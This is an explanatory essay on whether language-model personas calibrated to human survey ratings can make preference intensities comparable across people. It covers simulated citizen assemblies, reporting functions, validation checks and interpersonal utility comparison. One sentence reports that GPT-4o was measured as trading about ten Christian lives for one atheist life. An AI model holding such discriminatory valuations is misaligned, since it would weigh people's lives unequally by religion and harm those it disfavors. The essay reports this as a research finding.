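# Can Calibrating Simulated Citizens to Human Survey Ratings Make Their Preference Intensities Comparable?

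## Simulated citizens, rating scales and why averaging needs a common unit

A persona, or simulated citizen, is a language model answering questions as a particular person or kind of person, such as a married 58-year-old electrician in Ohio who votes Republican. Researchers write the description into the model's instructions, ask it a survey question and record the answer as they would a human respondent's. One model can play thousands of people cheaply, which makes it tempting to use personas in place of the public when deciding what an AI system should prefer.

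Doing that means adding up what different people want, which raises a problem much older than language models. Two people who both rate an outcome 7 out of 10 may not want it equally. Researchers usually check personas by comparing their answers with those of human respondents. Whether agreement between the two could make strengths of preference comparable depends on what a rating measures.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 640 Korean profiles, each with a free-text narrative, and had them choose between two positions on eight policy questions for each profile. The models' answers differed from human survey results by 23 to 31 percentage points on average and varied far too little between personas. On one question about work and family, practically all of the main model's personas took the same side, compared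 with 61% of the people surveyed. So even simple votes often come out wrong. This problem is separate from the lack of a common unit, which would remain even if every persona answered exactly like its human counterpart.

### A citizen assembly as a training target

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) use personas to set the target for an AI system. They had measured language models' own preferences and disliked some of what they found. GPT-4o, for instance, would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. As a remedy, they propose simulating a citizen assembly, whose members are normally drawn from the public by lot, with personas in place of the members.

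The researchers start from 373 possible outcomes and 12,746 questions, each of which pits one outcome against another. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to the United States adopting a national carbon tax. For every question they draw six citizen profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey, with age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. They add a party at random, Democrat or Republican with equal chances. The model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then plays each citizen, under instructions to keep to the biases and beliefs that fit the profile. (The same instructions tell Democrats not to assume far-left ideologies and Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which presumably moves some votes.) Each citizen votes for one of the two outcomes. With K citizens, the assembly's probability of preferring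 the first outcome, o₁, to the second, o₂, is

p = (number of votes for o₁) / K.

With K = 6, p can only move in sixths.

This p is the training target for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training minimises −p log P(o₁) − (1 − p) log P(o₂), where P(o₁) and P(o₂) are the model's probabilities of choosing each outcome. This expression is smallest when P(o₁) equals p, so if four out of six citizens chose the carbon tax over some alternative, training moves the model towards choosing it two times in three. To protect the model's general abilities, a second term keeps its internal states on ordinary text close to what they were before training. On 2,550 held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

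### Why a vote share is not a strength of preference

The method records each citizen's vote but not the intensity of their preference, meaning how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Suppose that, on a scale that measures intensity correctly, four citizens prefer x to y by 5 units each and two prefer y to x by 40 units each. The vote share for x is 4/6, although total intensity favors y by 80 to 20. If the four instead preferred x by 40 units each and the two preferred y by 5, the vote share for x would still be 4/6.

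Mazeika and colleagues write that the relative frequencies of the votes "capture nuances" in the assembly's utilities. This is true in one sense: a 4–2 split and a 6–0 split give different targets, where a bare majority label would give the same one. But the nuance is how divided the assembly is. It is easy to mistake it for intensity once somebody converts the fractions into utilities, as the paper does for language models' own choices. There the researchers use a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell-shaped distribution and derives the chance of choosing x over y from the distance between the two means:

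P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A model that had learned a share of 4/6 exactly would show a gap between the means of about 0.43, in units of the noise in the denominator. At 5/6 the gap is about 0.97. One citizen in six has changed sides and the apparent utility difference has more than doubled, whether or not anybody cares more than before.

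The small assembly also adds sampling noise. If the public were evenly divided, six independent draws would split 3–3 only 31% of the time, and the rest of the time the target would show a majority that does not exist. More personas would reduce this noise, but even sixty thousand would only give a precise vote share, not a measure of how strongly people hold their preferences.

The same loss of information occurs when language models are trained in the usual way on human feedback, with people picking the better of two outputs. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage as "distortion", which is the highest average utility a method could have achieved with full knowledge of people's utilities, divided by the average utility it does achieve. If people always vote for the option they prefer, a voter with a strong preference can cast the same vote as one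 who is just breaking a tie, and a voting rule cannot distinguish the two.

Real choices waver, which helps somewhat. In the authors' model a person picks x over y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, u is the person's utility, between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply choices follow utilities. Someone who hardly cares will choose almost at random. Many repeated choices by one person would therefore reveal the sizes of that person's preferences. With a single comparison from each person in a mixed population, however, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

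(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so in some populations the best option would give people about 2.5 times the average utility that the method delivers. Even the positive part of this result assumes that everyone has the same β. A person who answers erratically out of boredom looks the same in the data as one who does not care much.

### Ratings and reporting functions

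A vote doesn't record how strongly each citizen prefers an outcome. A designer could instead have each persona rate how much it wants each of the two outcomes from 0 to 100, average the ratings and steer the AI system towards the outcome with the higher average. Two citizens who care a great deal could then outweigh four who barely care.

Whether they would outweigh them correctly depends on how people turn a feeling into a number. Economists who study self-reported well-being call the rule by which a person does this a reporting function, a term that Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, take from the economist Andrew Oswald. Their opening illustration is a happiness scale from 0 to 100 on which one person's 70 corresponds to another person's 80. The simplest reporting function is a straight line:

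r = a + b·u.

Here r is the rating and u is the utility of the outcome to the person. The shifter, a, moves all of someone's ratings up or down. The stretcher, b, is positive and is the number of points their rating rises for each extra unit of utility. A cautious respondent who keeps all their ratings between 40 and 60 may have a small b, and someone who uses the whole scale for the same feelings has a large one.

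Take one person's ratings of two outcomes and subtract:

r(A) − r(B) = b·[u(A) − u(B)].

Without the shifter, the gap between ratings equals the intensity multiplied by the stretcher, and we can't separate the two from the ratings alone. A gap of 20 points could come from a strong preference and a small stretcher or from a weak preference and a large one. People differ both in the state they are reporting on and in how they report it, which Benjamin and colleagues call the fundamental identification problem of scale use. They found substantial differences in scale use among 3,358 online respondents.

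A straight-line reporting function is a generous assumption. If someone's function is curved, ten points near the top of the scale stand for a different intensity from ten points in the middle, so the ratings don't give the relative sizes of even that one person's preferences. Benjamin and colleagues assume that a straight line converts one respondent's ratings into another's, which can be true even if the reporting functions are curved. Their shifters and stretchers describe each person relative to the average respondent, without measuring utility itself.

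### Comparing levels and comparing differences

It is easy to confuse comparing people's levels of well-being (whether Ana is better off under A than Ben is under B) with comparing differences (whether Ana gains more from having A instead of B than Ben loses). Differences can be comparable even when levels are not. For example, a rise of five degrees Celsius is the same as a rise of five kelvins, although the two scales' zeros are 273 degrees apart. Someone who didn't know this offset could still compare rises across the two scales, but not temperatures.

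Averaging needs only the comparison of differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states the condition by asking which changes to the numbers leave the information in them untouched. Under unit comparability one may multiply everybody's utilities by the same positive number k and add to each person's utilities a constant of their own, cᵢ. The sum over people then changes from A to B as follows:

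Σ[k·uᵢ(A) + cᵢ] − Σ[k·uᵢ(B) + cᵢ] = k·Σ[uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)].

The personal constants cancel, and k cannot change the sign because it is positive. The ranking by total utility therefore holds even if people's zero points are not comparable at all. But if each person has a separate multiplier kᵢ, the right-hand side becomes Σkᵢ·[uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)], a weighted sum whose sign can depend on the weights.

Maximin, which picks the outcome whose worst-off person is best off, requires comparing people's utility levels but does not need a common unit. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that if utilities cannot be compared between people at all, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds, even when each person's own utility differences are meaningful. With three or more alternatives, no rule can at once handle every possible set of utilities, produce a complete and consistent ranking, respect unanimity, rank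 each pair of alternatives using only the utilities for that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator.

The constants cancel because the same people rate both outcomes. If one set of personas rated A and another set rated B, the difference between the averages would partly reflect which set had the more generous raters.

### Ana and Ben

Ana rates outcome A at 80 and outcome B at 60. Ben rates A at 40 and B at 50. If they vote, the outcomes tie. If their ratings are averaged, A wins by 60 to 55, because Ana's 20-point preference for A outweighs Ben's 10-point preference for B.

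If Ben uses a third as much of the scale as Ana for each unit of intensity, his difference of −10 is −30 in Ana's units, and B wins by 10. The result depends only on the ratio of Ben's stretcher to Ana's. A has the larger total if the ratio is above one half, B does if it is below one half, and they tie if it is exactly one half.

In the table, Ana's utilities are assumed to equal her ratings, and Ben's reporting function varies by row. Ben's ratings are 40 and 50 in every row.

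| Ben's reporting function | Ben's utility from A | Ben's utility from B | Higher total | Better for the worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = u | 40 | 50 | A (120 to 110) | B (50 to 40) |
| r = −30 + u | 70 | 80 | A (150 to 140) | A (70 to 60) |
| r = 10 + u/3 | 90 | 120 | B (180 to 170) | A (80 to 60) |

Only Ben's shifter changes between the first and second rows. A still leads by 10 on total utility, but the maximin choice switches from B to A. In the third row the stretcher changes too, and total utility now favors B.

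Researchers who follow the same people over time often subtract each person's average from their ratings (economists call this using individual fixed effects). This removes differences in where people centre the scale but not in how much of it they use. Differences in centre are harmless when we add up the same people's ratings for each outcome, because they shift every total equally. Stretching everyone's ratings to fill the whole scale would go further. But with only two outcomes, Ana's ratings become 100 and 0 and Ben's become 0 and 100, so the outcomes tie and the ratings carry no more information than votes. With more outcomes some information survives, but the procedure still treats every difference in spread as a difference in scale use, when Ana's spread may be wider because she cares more. Benjamin and colleagues object to standardising each respondent's answers for this reason,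 because it confounds how people use the scale with real differences in what they are reporting.

Suppose a laboratory builds personas of Ana and Ben that answer 80, 60, 40 and 50, matching the human survey perfectly. All three rows of the table fit those four numbers equally well, including the row in which B has the higher total, so the personas provide no more basis for choosing between A and B than the people's own ratings did.

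## How personas' ratings are checked against human surveys

Personas reproduce people's answers only roughly, and researchers check the match with several tests, some much stricter than others. Suppose a third person, Cara, joins Ana and Ben and rates outcome A at 60 and outcome B at 40. Each set of personas in the table passes one more check than the set above it. The last column triples the difference between Ben's ratings, which is the correction needed if he used a third as much of the scale as Ana and Cara.

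| | Ana (A, B) | Ben (A, B) | Cara (A, B) | Total lead of A | Lead with Ben's difference tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | 80, 60 | 40, 50 | 60, 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Personas with the right averages | 60, 50 | 60, 50 | 60, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Right distributions as well | 80, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 50 | 30 | −10 |
| Right correlation as well | 40, 50 | 60, 40 | 80, 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Right individuals as well | 80, 60 | 40, 50 | 60, 40 | 30 | 10 |

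In the raw ratings, A leads by 30 in every row. If people's ratings were already in a common unit, a designer who needed only their average could therefore use just the weakest check. But after correcting for how each person uses the scale, the results differ between rows, and B wins in one of them. Each correction applies to a particular person, so it requires personas that get that person's answers right.

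### Averages and distributions

The weakest check compares the personas' mean rating on each question with the people's. It detects personas whose ratings are too high or too low on average, but not whether their ratings vary as much as people's do. In the row where all three personas answer 60 and 50, the means match exactly even though the personas don't disagree at all.

Comparing whole distributions, meaning the share of respondents at each point of the scale, would expose those three. Early hopes for personas rested partly on such comparisons. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed backstories of Americans in *Out of One, Many* (2023) and found that its answers came close to the human distribution for some surveys and groups. Bisbee and colleagues cautioned a year later, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, that synthetic answers could match human averages while varying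 too little, and that results changed with the prompt's wording and with model updates.

Personas from newer models still vary their answers too little. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. They gave 37 recent language models the profiles of 100 of these employees, with facts such as age, role and years in the job, and had the models fill in the same questionnaire. The standard deviation of one employee's answers across the questions averaged 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for one persona's. The personas chose the ends of the scale less often than people did and the midpoint more often, despite instructions to use the full range.

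Calibration can force the distribution of simulated answers to match that of a human survey. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) do this one question at a time. They pool the simulated answers, order them from lowest to highest and reassign them so that the share at each point equals the share in the human survey. If a tenth of people answer 7 and none of the personas do, the top tenth of the simulated answers becomes 7. The distributions then match however the personas were written, so the match is no longer evidence for one way of writing them over another. The methods still differ, mainly in how well a persona's answers fit together and how stable they are.

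This adjustment is the same for every persona, or for every persona of one political party. It can make a population's cautious ratings more extreme, but it can't account for Ben being more cautious with the scale than Ana. Differences in the human ratings also reflect both how strongly people feel and how they use the scale, and personas that match the distribution of those ratings reproduce both effects without separating them.

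### Correlations between answers

The personas with the right distributions have the answers shuffled among them. Ana's persona rates A at 80 and B at 40, a combination no real respondent gave. The correlation between the ratings of A and B is 0.5 among the three people but −1 among these personas. Comparing the people's correlations between questions with the personas' would reveal this mismatch.

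Simulated Democrats and Republicans often follow the party line much more closely than real ones do. Bang and colleagues described respondents to three American surveys by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and gave the descriptions to models from three families. The personas' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in people's. Matching each question's overall distribution of answers to the human one still left the correlations across issues 1.5 to 2.4 times too strong on one survey.

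To bring the correlations across issues closer to the human level, the researchers give each persona a level of political engagement, priorities among six broad values, and lasting departures from its party's line on particular issues. Less engaged personas depart more. On the same survey, this lowered the correlations with the model Qwen3.8-27B to 1.10 times the human level, close to the ratio of 1.06 between two separate samples of people. The researchers draw these traits at random, so the traits don't describe anyone in the survey.

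Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, ran a different test that starts from real people's answers, using 15 psychological questionnaires and a panel of 2,058 people. They gave a model one person's word-for-word answers to one questionnaire and had it fill in another as that person, repeating this for 40 people per pair of questionnaires. They correlated people's real scores on the first questionnaire with the simulated scores on the second, and compared the result with the correlation in the human panel. Across 139 pairings, the simulated correlations correlated with the human ones at 0.70 to 0.73 for all three models. The simulated correlations had the right sign in 83% to 87% of pairings, but their size was off by 0.19 to 0.32 on average.

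It is hard to judge how good this is because Lee and Wang did not compare it with a simpler method. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared their language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that reproduces each question's distribution and the correlations between questions without a language model. On their combined score for similarity to the human data, where 1 is perfect, the best language model reached 0.81. A copula fitted to the other 163 employees reached 0.82, and the 100 employees' own answers reached 0.89. The comparison somewhat favors the copula, which was fitted to human answers, while the language models were given only profiles. But anyone who has collected enough human answers to validate personas could fit a copula to them.

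Correlations have no units, which makes them a poor check on scale use. If every persona squeezes its answers towards the middle by the same factor, the correlations don't change. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore call the compression they found "invisible to correlation-based comparisons". Differences in scale use between people do affect correlations. If some people rate everything high, answers to unrelated questions will be positively correlated. Personas could reproduce those correlations and pass the check because their opinions on the questions are related, even though the human correlations came only from rating habits.

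### Predicting a particular person's answers

In the row with the right correlation, Ana's persona gives Ben's answers, Ben's gives Cara's and Cara's gives Ana's. Together, the personas reproduce the group's answers exactly, even though each one gives the wrong person's answers. To detect such mismatches, researchers withhold some of a real person's answers and have the persona predict them.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, compared personas' answers with those of the real people they were based on, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey with more than 900 answers per respondent from 2023 alone. They built personas of 500 respondents, using 60 combinations of three models with different prompts and amounts of information, and tested them on 183 withheld questions. Their accuracy score is one minus the error divided by the largest possible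 error, so a persona that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83.3%. The best combination averaged 78.8%.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering 4 would score 71% if people's answers were spread evenly over such a scale. Kinzinger and Hartmann themselves cite an evaluation by Peng and colleagues (2025) in which personas with no profile scored almost as well as personas with a full one (0.734 versus 0.748), while random answers scored 0.629.

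Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They asked two models 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without eight facts about each respondent in the prompt, and compared the answers with those of over 2,300 American respondents. The figures below are the shares of model answers that exactly matched the respondent's.

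| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | – |
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Both models clearly did better than guessing, and the profile made no significant difference to either one's accuracy. One model is old and the other is small, so this doesn't settle what current models can do with a profile. But a model can look accurate by predicting roughly what Americans say in general, even if it has no useful information about the individual respondent.

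A high rank-order correlation is harder to achieve in this way, because the personas have to put people in the right order on each question. Kinzinger and Hartmann's best figure was 0.590, for personas that had the respondent's earlier answers in full. In Peng and colleagues' study, the correlation across respondents was only 0.197. Lee and Wang's models reproduced the correlations between questionnaires fairly well, but the correlation between a persona's score and its own person's score averaged only 0.15 to 0.21. When one of the models received answers to fourteen questionnaires instead of one, the average rose to 0.42, but the correlations ranged from 0.03 for one trait to 0.82 for another.

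Rank order, like any correlation, doesn't change when every rating is stretched by the same factor, so personas that halve every difference between people still put them in the right order. The accuracy score would reflect the smaller differences, but they also improve it when the model is unsure, since an answer near the middle can't miss by much. Only personas that get each answer right, as in the last row of the table, also reproduce how each person uses the scale. They do it by repeating Ben's 40 and 50, so his stretcher remains unknown.

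### Asking the same question twice

People don't repeat their own answers exactly, so J. S. Park and colleagues (2026), whose results Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise, divide a persona's accuracy in predicting a person's answers by that person's accuracy in repeating them two weeks later. On questions from the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, this ratio was 0.83 for personas built from two-hour interviews and 0.74 for those built from demographic facts alone.

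Researchers can also check whether personas are as stable as people. Bang and colleagues define reliability as

reliability = V(between) / [V(between) + V(within)],

where V(between) is the variance of different personas' average answers to a question and V(within) is the average variance of one persona's answers when asked repeatedly. They divide the result by the correlation between people's own answers on two occasions. On a panel of Americans who answered the same questions ten days apart, people moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint 8.1% of the time. Seven kinds of persona that the researchers had set up as competitors to their own did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when played by Qwen3.8-27B.

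Consistency also matters for the correlation check. A common way to correct personas that follow the party line too closely is to make their answers more random, which removes the excess correlation but also much of the persona's consistency. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at 90% of human reliability, their own personas had the smallest correlation error in all six combinations of model and survey, though the error was still larger than a second sample of people would have had.

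Personas can also be too steady. With another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Bang and colleagues' personas crossed the midpoint only 0.4% of the time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran the same 30 profiles through each of 31 models 20 times and found a median reliability of 0.87, above a published human figure of 0.78. Some of the instability in people's answers comes from real changes of mind between the two interviews, and a model given an identical prompt has no such reason to change its answer.

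Stable habits in how people use a rating scale also raise reliability. Suppose everybody in a population feels the same about an outcome, but differences in scale use give their average ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. If each person's answers vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 5, reliability is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, all of it due to scale use. Personas that match this figure may be reproducing either stable opinions or stable habits of scale use.

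### Measurement invariance

Of all these checks, measurement invariance comes closest to asking about scale use directly. Psychologists use it to find out whether a questionnaire works in the same way in two groups, such as speakers of two languages. For each item they assume

x = τ + λ·η + error,

where x is the rating and η is the underlying trait. The intercept τ and the loading λ correspond to the shifter and the stretcher, except that they describe an item instead of a person. The test proceeds in steps. It asks first whether the same items go with the same traits in both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the intercepts are. With people as one group and personas as the other, it could detect that personas at the same level of work engagement agree more readily with one of the items, or that a question hardly responds to the trait in personas although it does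 in people.

Passing every test would still leave two gaps. First, the equation uses the same τ and λ for everyone in a group, so if people differ widely in how they use the scale and the personas copy that mixture, the two groups would come out as equivalent. Second, the unit of the trait is a convention, which researchers usually fix by setting one loading to 1. If every persona used half as much of the scale as people do on every item, the loadings would look the same in both groups, and the personas' trait would seem to vary half as much. Loadings alone can't reveal this, but the intercepts may if people rate some items much higher than others.

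Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried a test of this kind but left it out of their scores because the statistical models did not converge reliably on the shorter scales with a sample of this size. They instead used Tucker's φ, a measure of similarity between two sets of loadings that equals 1 when one set is an exact multiple of the other. To estimate chance similarity, they recomputed φ with the items scrambled. On a questionnaire about work performance, φ averaged 0.83, against 0.37 for scrambled items, and all 30 models with a usable solution scored above chance. On one about attitudes to change, it averaged 0.77 against 0.73, and only 16 of 37 models scored above chance. The personas' answers therefore had a recognisably human structure on the first questionnaire, but barely more than chance on the second. Because multiplying all the loadings by the same amount doesn't change φ, it would be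 equally high if the personas used a tenth of the scale.

### What agreement allows researchers to conclude

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) examine what researchers may infer once personas have done well on checks like these in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They call most validation heuristic, meaning that a researcher shows that simulated and human answers resemble each other in some studies, then uses personas in place of people in related ones. They accept this for exploratory work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running on people, but not for confirming a hypothesis, because resemblance does not rule out systematic error.

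Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues (2025), Hullman and colleagues give two conditions under which simulated answers could replace human ones. The first is that the model has not trained on the questions the researcher wants to generalise to, since otherwise its accuracy on the tested questions may come from memorisation. A researcher can get around this by defining a fixed set of questions and testing a random sample of them. The second is that replacing human answers with simulated ones does not change the averages the researcher uses to calculate the result. Small errors are enough to violate this condition. If Democratic personas rate a policy 3 points too high and Republican personas rate it 3 points too low, the overall average is right in an evenly split population, but the gap between the parties is wrong by 6 points. Hullman and colleagues remark that a researcher who could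 be sure of this second condition would no longer need the simulation.

They prefer what they call statistical calibration, which corrects the final estimate instead of the individual answers. The researcher surveys some people, simulates those same people, and simulates a much larger sample from the same population. The estimated average is then

Ȳ − λ·(F̄₁ − F̄₂).

Here Ȳ is the people's average rating, F̄₁ is the average rating from the personas of those same people, and F̄₂ is the average from the larger simulated sample. λ is a weight (not a loading), chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose that 500 people average 62, their personas average 70, and 20,000 further personas average 68. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 − (70 − 68) = 60. The personas' 8-point error cancels out, and the 2-point difference between the persona averages suggests that the 500 people were slightly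 more favorable than the population. With large enough samples, this method works even if the personas are badly biased, but the gain in precision so far is modest. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones improved precision no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have.

Every term in that formula is a rating, and the formula estimates the average rating the survey would have found if the whole population had answered. That average still reflects how each person habitually uses the scale. Checks of correlations, individuals' answers or reliability likewise measure agreement with what people report. A successful check therefore supports at most the claim that the persona predicts what a person would report, within the measured error, for questions like those tested, asked in the same words and on the same scale.

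## Why agreement with human ratings does not establish comparability

A designer whose personas predict people's ratings well might add up the predicted ratings and treat the total as what the public wants. The argument against doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers fit personas to people's reports, or accept them because they match those reports.
2. Each report depends both on the intensity of the person's preference and on their reporting function.
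3. Reports alone do not separate the two.
4. Even a perfect fit is therefore compatible with any set of positive stretchers.

As with Ana and Ben, which outcome has the larger total can depend on the stretchers, so a perfect fit does not settle the question. *Can happiness measures be calibrated?* (Ingelström and van der Deijl, 2021) describes the same obstacle in happiness research and calls it the Two Unknowns Problem. The unknowns are how happy someone is and the standards by which they judge their happiness.

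### Why ratings cannot separate intensity from scale use

Premise 3 has a short proof. Take someone with the linear reporting function r = a + b·u. Multiply all their utilities by a positive number k and divide their stretcher by k. Their rating of any outcome becomes

a + (b/k)·(k·u) = a + b·u = r.

Suppose we multiply all of a person's utilities by k and divide the factor that converts those utilities into ratings by k. Their ratings stay the same, although they now care k times as much about everything. Asking about more outcomes doesn't help, because each new rating adds another unknown utility and the conversion factor is still unknown. If the relationship between utilities and ratings can be curved, even more combinations of utilities and reporting functions fit the same ratings.

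We can choose a different k for each person. Write Δᵢ for the number of points by which person i rates A above B. A's lead in total utility is then

Σ Δᵢ / bᵢ.

We know each Δᵢ from the ratings, but each bᵢ could be any positive number. If at least one person prefers A and at least one prefers B, we can put A ahead by making bᵢ small enough for someone who prefers A, or put B ahead by doing the same for someone who prefers B. The ratings therefore determine which outcome is ahead only if nobody disagrees about which is better. A perfectly fitted persona has the same Δᵢ as the person it simulates, so replacing people with personas leaves the same unknowns in the sum.

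The economist William Stanley Jevons made this point about minds in general in 1871. One person might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, he wrote, but if the ratio were the same for everything, "we should never be able to discover the difference". List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, shows that the point holds even with unrealistically rich evidence. He supposes that researchers know everybody's preferences, including those between gambles, and can observe some reaction to every switch from one outcome to another, such as a facial expression, a heartbeat or neural activity. The evidence would fit equally well if one person's utilities were multiplied by 10 and the rate at which that person's utility turns into the observable reaction were divided by 10.

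The proof shows that surveys, choices, prices and brain scans cannot, on their own, establish that intensities are comparable across people. To compare people, a researcher needs a bridging assumption, a premise that equal readings on some measure mean equal intensities in different people. The agreement between calibrated personas and human ratings neither supplies such a premise nor gives any evidence for one.

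### Three complaints about circularity

People who call the calibration of personas circular may have any of three complaints in mind, and each calls for a different remedy.

Nobody has solved the problem of comparing preference intensities between people from their ratings, and personas calibrated to those ratings have the same problem. If Ben's ratings understate his preferences relative to Ana's, a faithful persona of Ben understates them too. If somebody found out how Ben uses the scale, the designer could correct his persona's answers along with his own, so the problem is not strictly circular.

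A designer reasons in a circle if she trusts the personas' ratings as a common scale because they match people's, and then trusts people's ratings as a common scale because a language model has reproduced them. The ratings would have matched whatever the stretchers were, so the match can't support one set of stretchers over another. The validation studies described above generally avoid this mistake, because they claim only that personas' answers resemble human ones. But anyone who cites such a study as a reason to add the answers up is making it.

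The most radical objection is that there is no fact about whether Ana's preference is stronger than Ben's. If so, neither a better survey nor a better brain scan could settle the question. The designer could only adopt a convention for weighing Ana's preference against Ben's and defend it, presumably on ethical grounds.

One can accept some of these complaints without accepting the others. Ingelström and van der Deijl, for instance, assume that it can be true that Anna is happier than Bob, but question how anyone could find out.

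### Could people share a reading of the scale?

The argument would be much weaker if everyone used rating scales in the same way. Reports would still depend on a reporting function, as premise 2 states, but if that function were the same straight line for everyone, equal gaps between ratings would mean equal intensities.

Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, gives a reason to expect this. He starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that conversation is cooperative. Survey respondents want the researcher to understand them, so they try to use the scale as they expect others to use it. They can't confer, so they are like two strangers who have to meet in New York without having agreed on a time or place. When the economist Thomas Schelling put that problem to his students, the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station. Plant thinks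 rating scales have a similarly obvious solution.

For a happiness scale from 0 to 10, Plant proposes that 10 stands for the happiest anyone actually is and 0 for the unhappiest. The top score can't stand for the logical limit of happiness, because there isn't one. If it meant an ordinary good day, respondents could not report a better one, and if it meant each person's own best day so far, the same rating would mean different things for different people. Plant expects people to space the points in between evenly, because there are infinitely many uneven spacings and nobody could guess which one the others had picked. People will misjudge where the real limits lie, but he expects their errors to cancel out in a large group.

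Plant then sets out four conditions that are jointly sufficient for ratings to be comparable in this way, and he thinks each is necessary.

| Condition | What it requires | Some of Plant's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal cardinality | People experience the state in amounts | It makes sense to say that an acid bath would feel at least twice as bad as a stubbed toe |
| Linearity | Every point on the scale stands for the same change in the state | People's ratings of their own height rise in a straight line with their measured height |
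| Intertemporality | A person's endpoints stand for the same intensities at different times | Germans' memories of how their life satisfaction had changed roughly matched what they had reported over the years |
| Interpersonality | Different people's endpoints stand for the same intensities | Answers from around the world fill the whole scale in a rough bell shape |

The last two conditions also require the endpoints to cover everything people actually experience. Adding up the same people's ratings of two outcomes requires only unit comparability, which Plant calls minimal cardinality. This means everyone's scale must have the same length but can start at a different level.

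Interpersonality matters most here but has the weakest evidence. Plant reasons that answers would cluster near the middle if people treated 10 as the logical limit of happiness, and near the top if they treated it as an average day. Instead, the answers form a bell shape. But they could also do so if each person stretched the scale from their own worst to their own best. Respondents to the survey behind the graph are asked where they stand between the worst and the best possible life "for you", and that wording may well encourage them to use the scale this way. Plant cites a study in which American students judged their happiness against their own past, and evidence that people rate their health against others of their age. He gives the student study less weight than a worldwide survey because its sample was small and unrepresentative. That is usually reasonable, but the student study examined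 what people compare themselves with, which the bell shape cannot show.

Plant also points to immigrants to Canada, who came from more than 100 countries and whose life satisfaction ratings have about the same average and spread as those of other Canadians. This could mean that everyone used the same scale from the start, or that the newcomers learned to answer as Canadians do. Plant excludes the second possibility by assuming that people's scales don't change over time.

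Even people who followed Plant's rule perfectly might not end up with the same unit. The comparison with height is misleading here because Ana can see how tall people get, but she must infer other people's feelings from what they say and do. Suppose she feels everything twice as strongly as Ben does. Both have gathered that torture is about as bad as life gets, so both put it at 0, and both put the same great joys at 10. Each imagines these experiences with their own sensitivity, so Ana's scale covers twice the range of feeling that Ben's does, even though they agree on every label.

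Plant replies that evolution probably gave people similar sensitivities, since a person who feels too little pain, for example, is in constant danger. He adds that any remaining differences should be random and wash out in large samples. The evolutionary argument is plausible, though it hardly rules out a factor of two. Whether differences wash out depends on who has them. Let dᵢ be the true intensity of person i's preference for A over B, negative if they prefer B. Their rating gap is bᵢdᵢ, and across the population

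mean(b·d) = mean(b)·mean(d) + cov(b, d).

If the covariance is zero, meaning that people's stretchers are unrelated to what they prefer, the average rating gap has the same sign as the average intensity, so differences in scale use don't change which option is favored. But suppose that half the population prefers A by 10 units and has a stretcher of 1.5, while the other half prefers B by 12 units and has a stretcher of 1. The true average favors B by 1 unit, but the average rating favors A by 1.5 points, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. Plant allows that groups such as nations may differ systematically in how they use scales, and such differences can be correlated with differences in preference.

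If his hypothesis is right, human ratings were already comparable before anyone built a persona, and the evidence for the hypothesis comes from studies of people. An accurate persona would reproduce the common unit, but its accuracy would not be evidence that human ratings share one.

### Whether there is a fact to find

The proof above shows that evidence underdetermines comparisons of intensity between people, which does not make those comparisons meaningless. List distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy. Evidence underdetermines a claim if it fits both that claim and a rival that contradicts it. The claim is indeterminate if, in addition, no independent fact makes either of them true. The evidence we have underdetermines what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, but there is still a fact about what, if anything, he ate. To show that comparisons of intensity are indeterminate,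 one would have to add a philosophical premise, such as that there are no facts about minds beyond what observation could in principle reveal.

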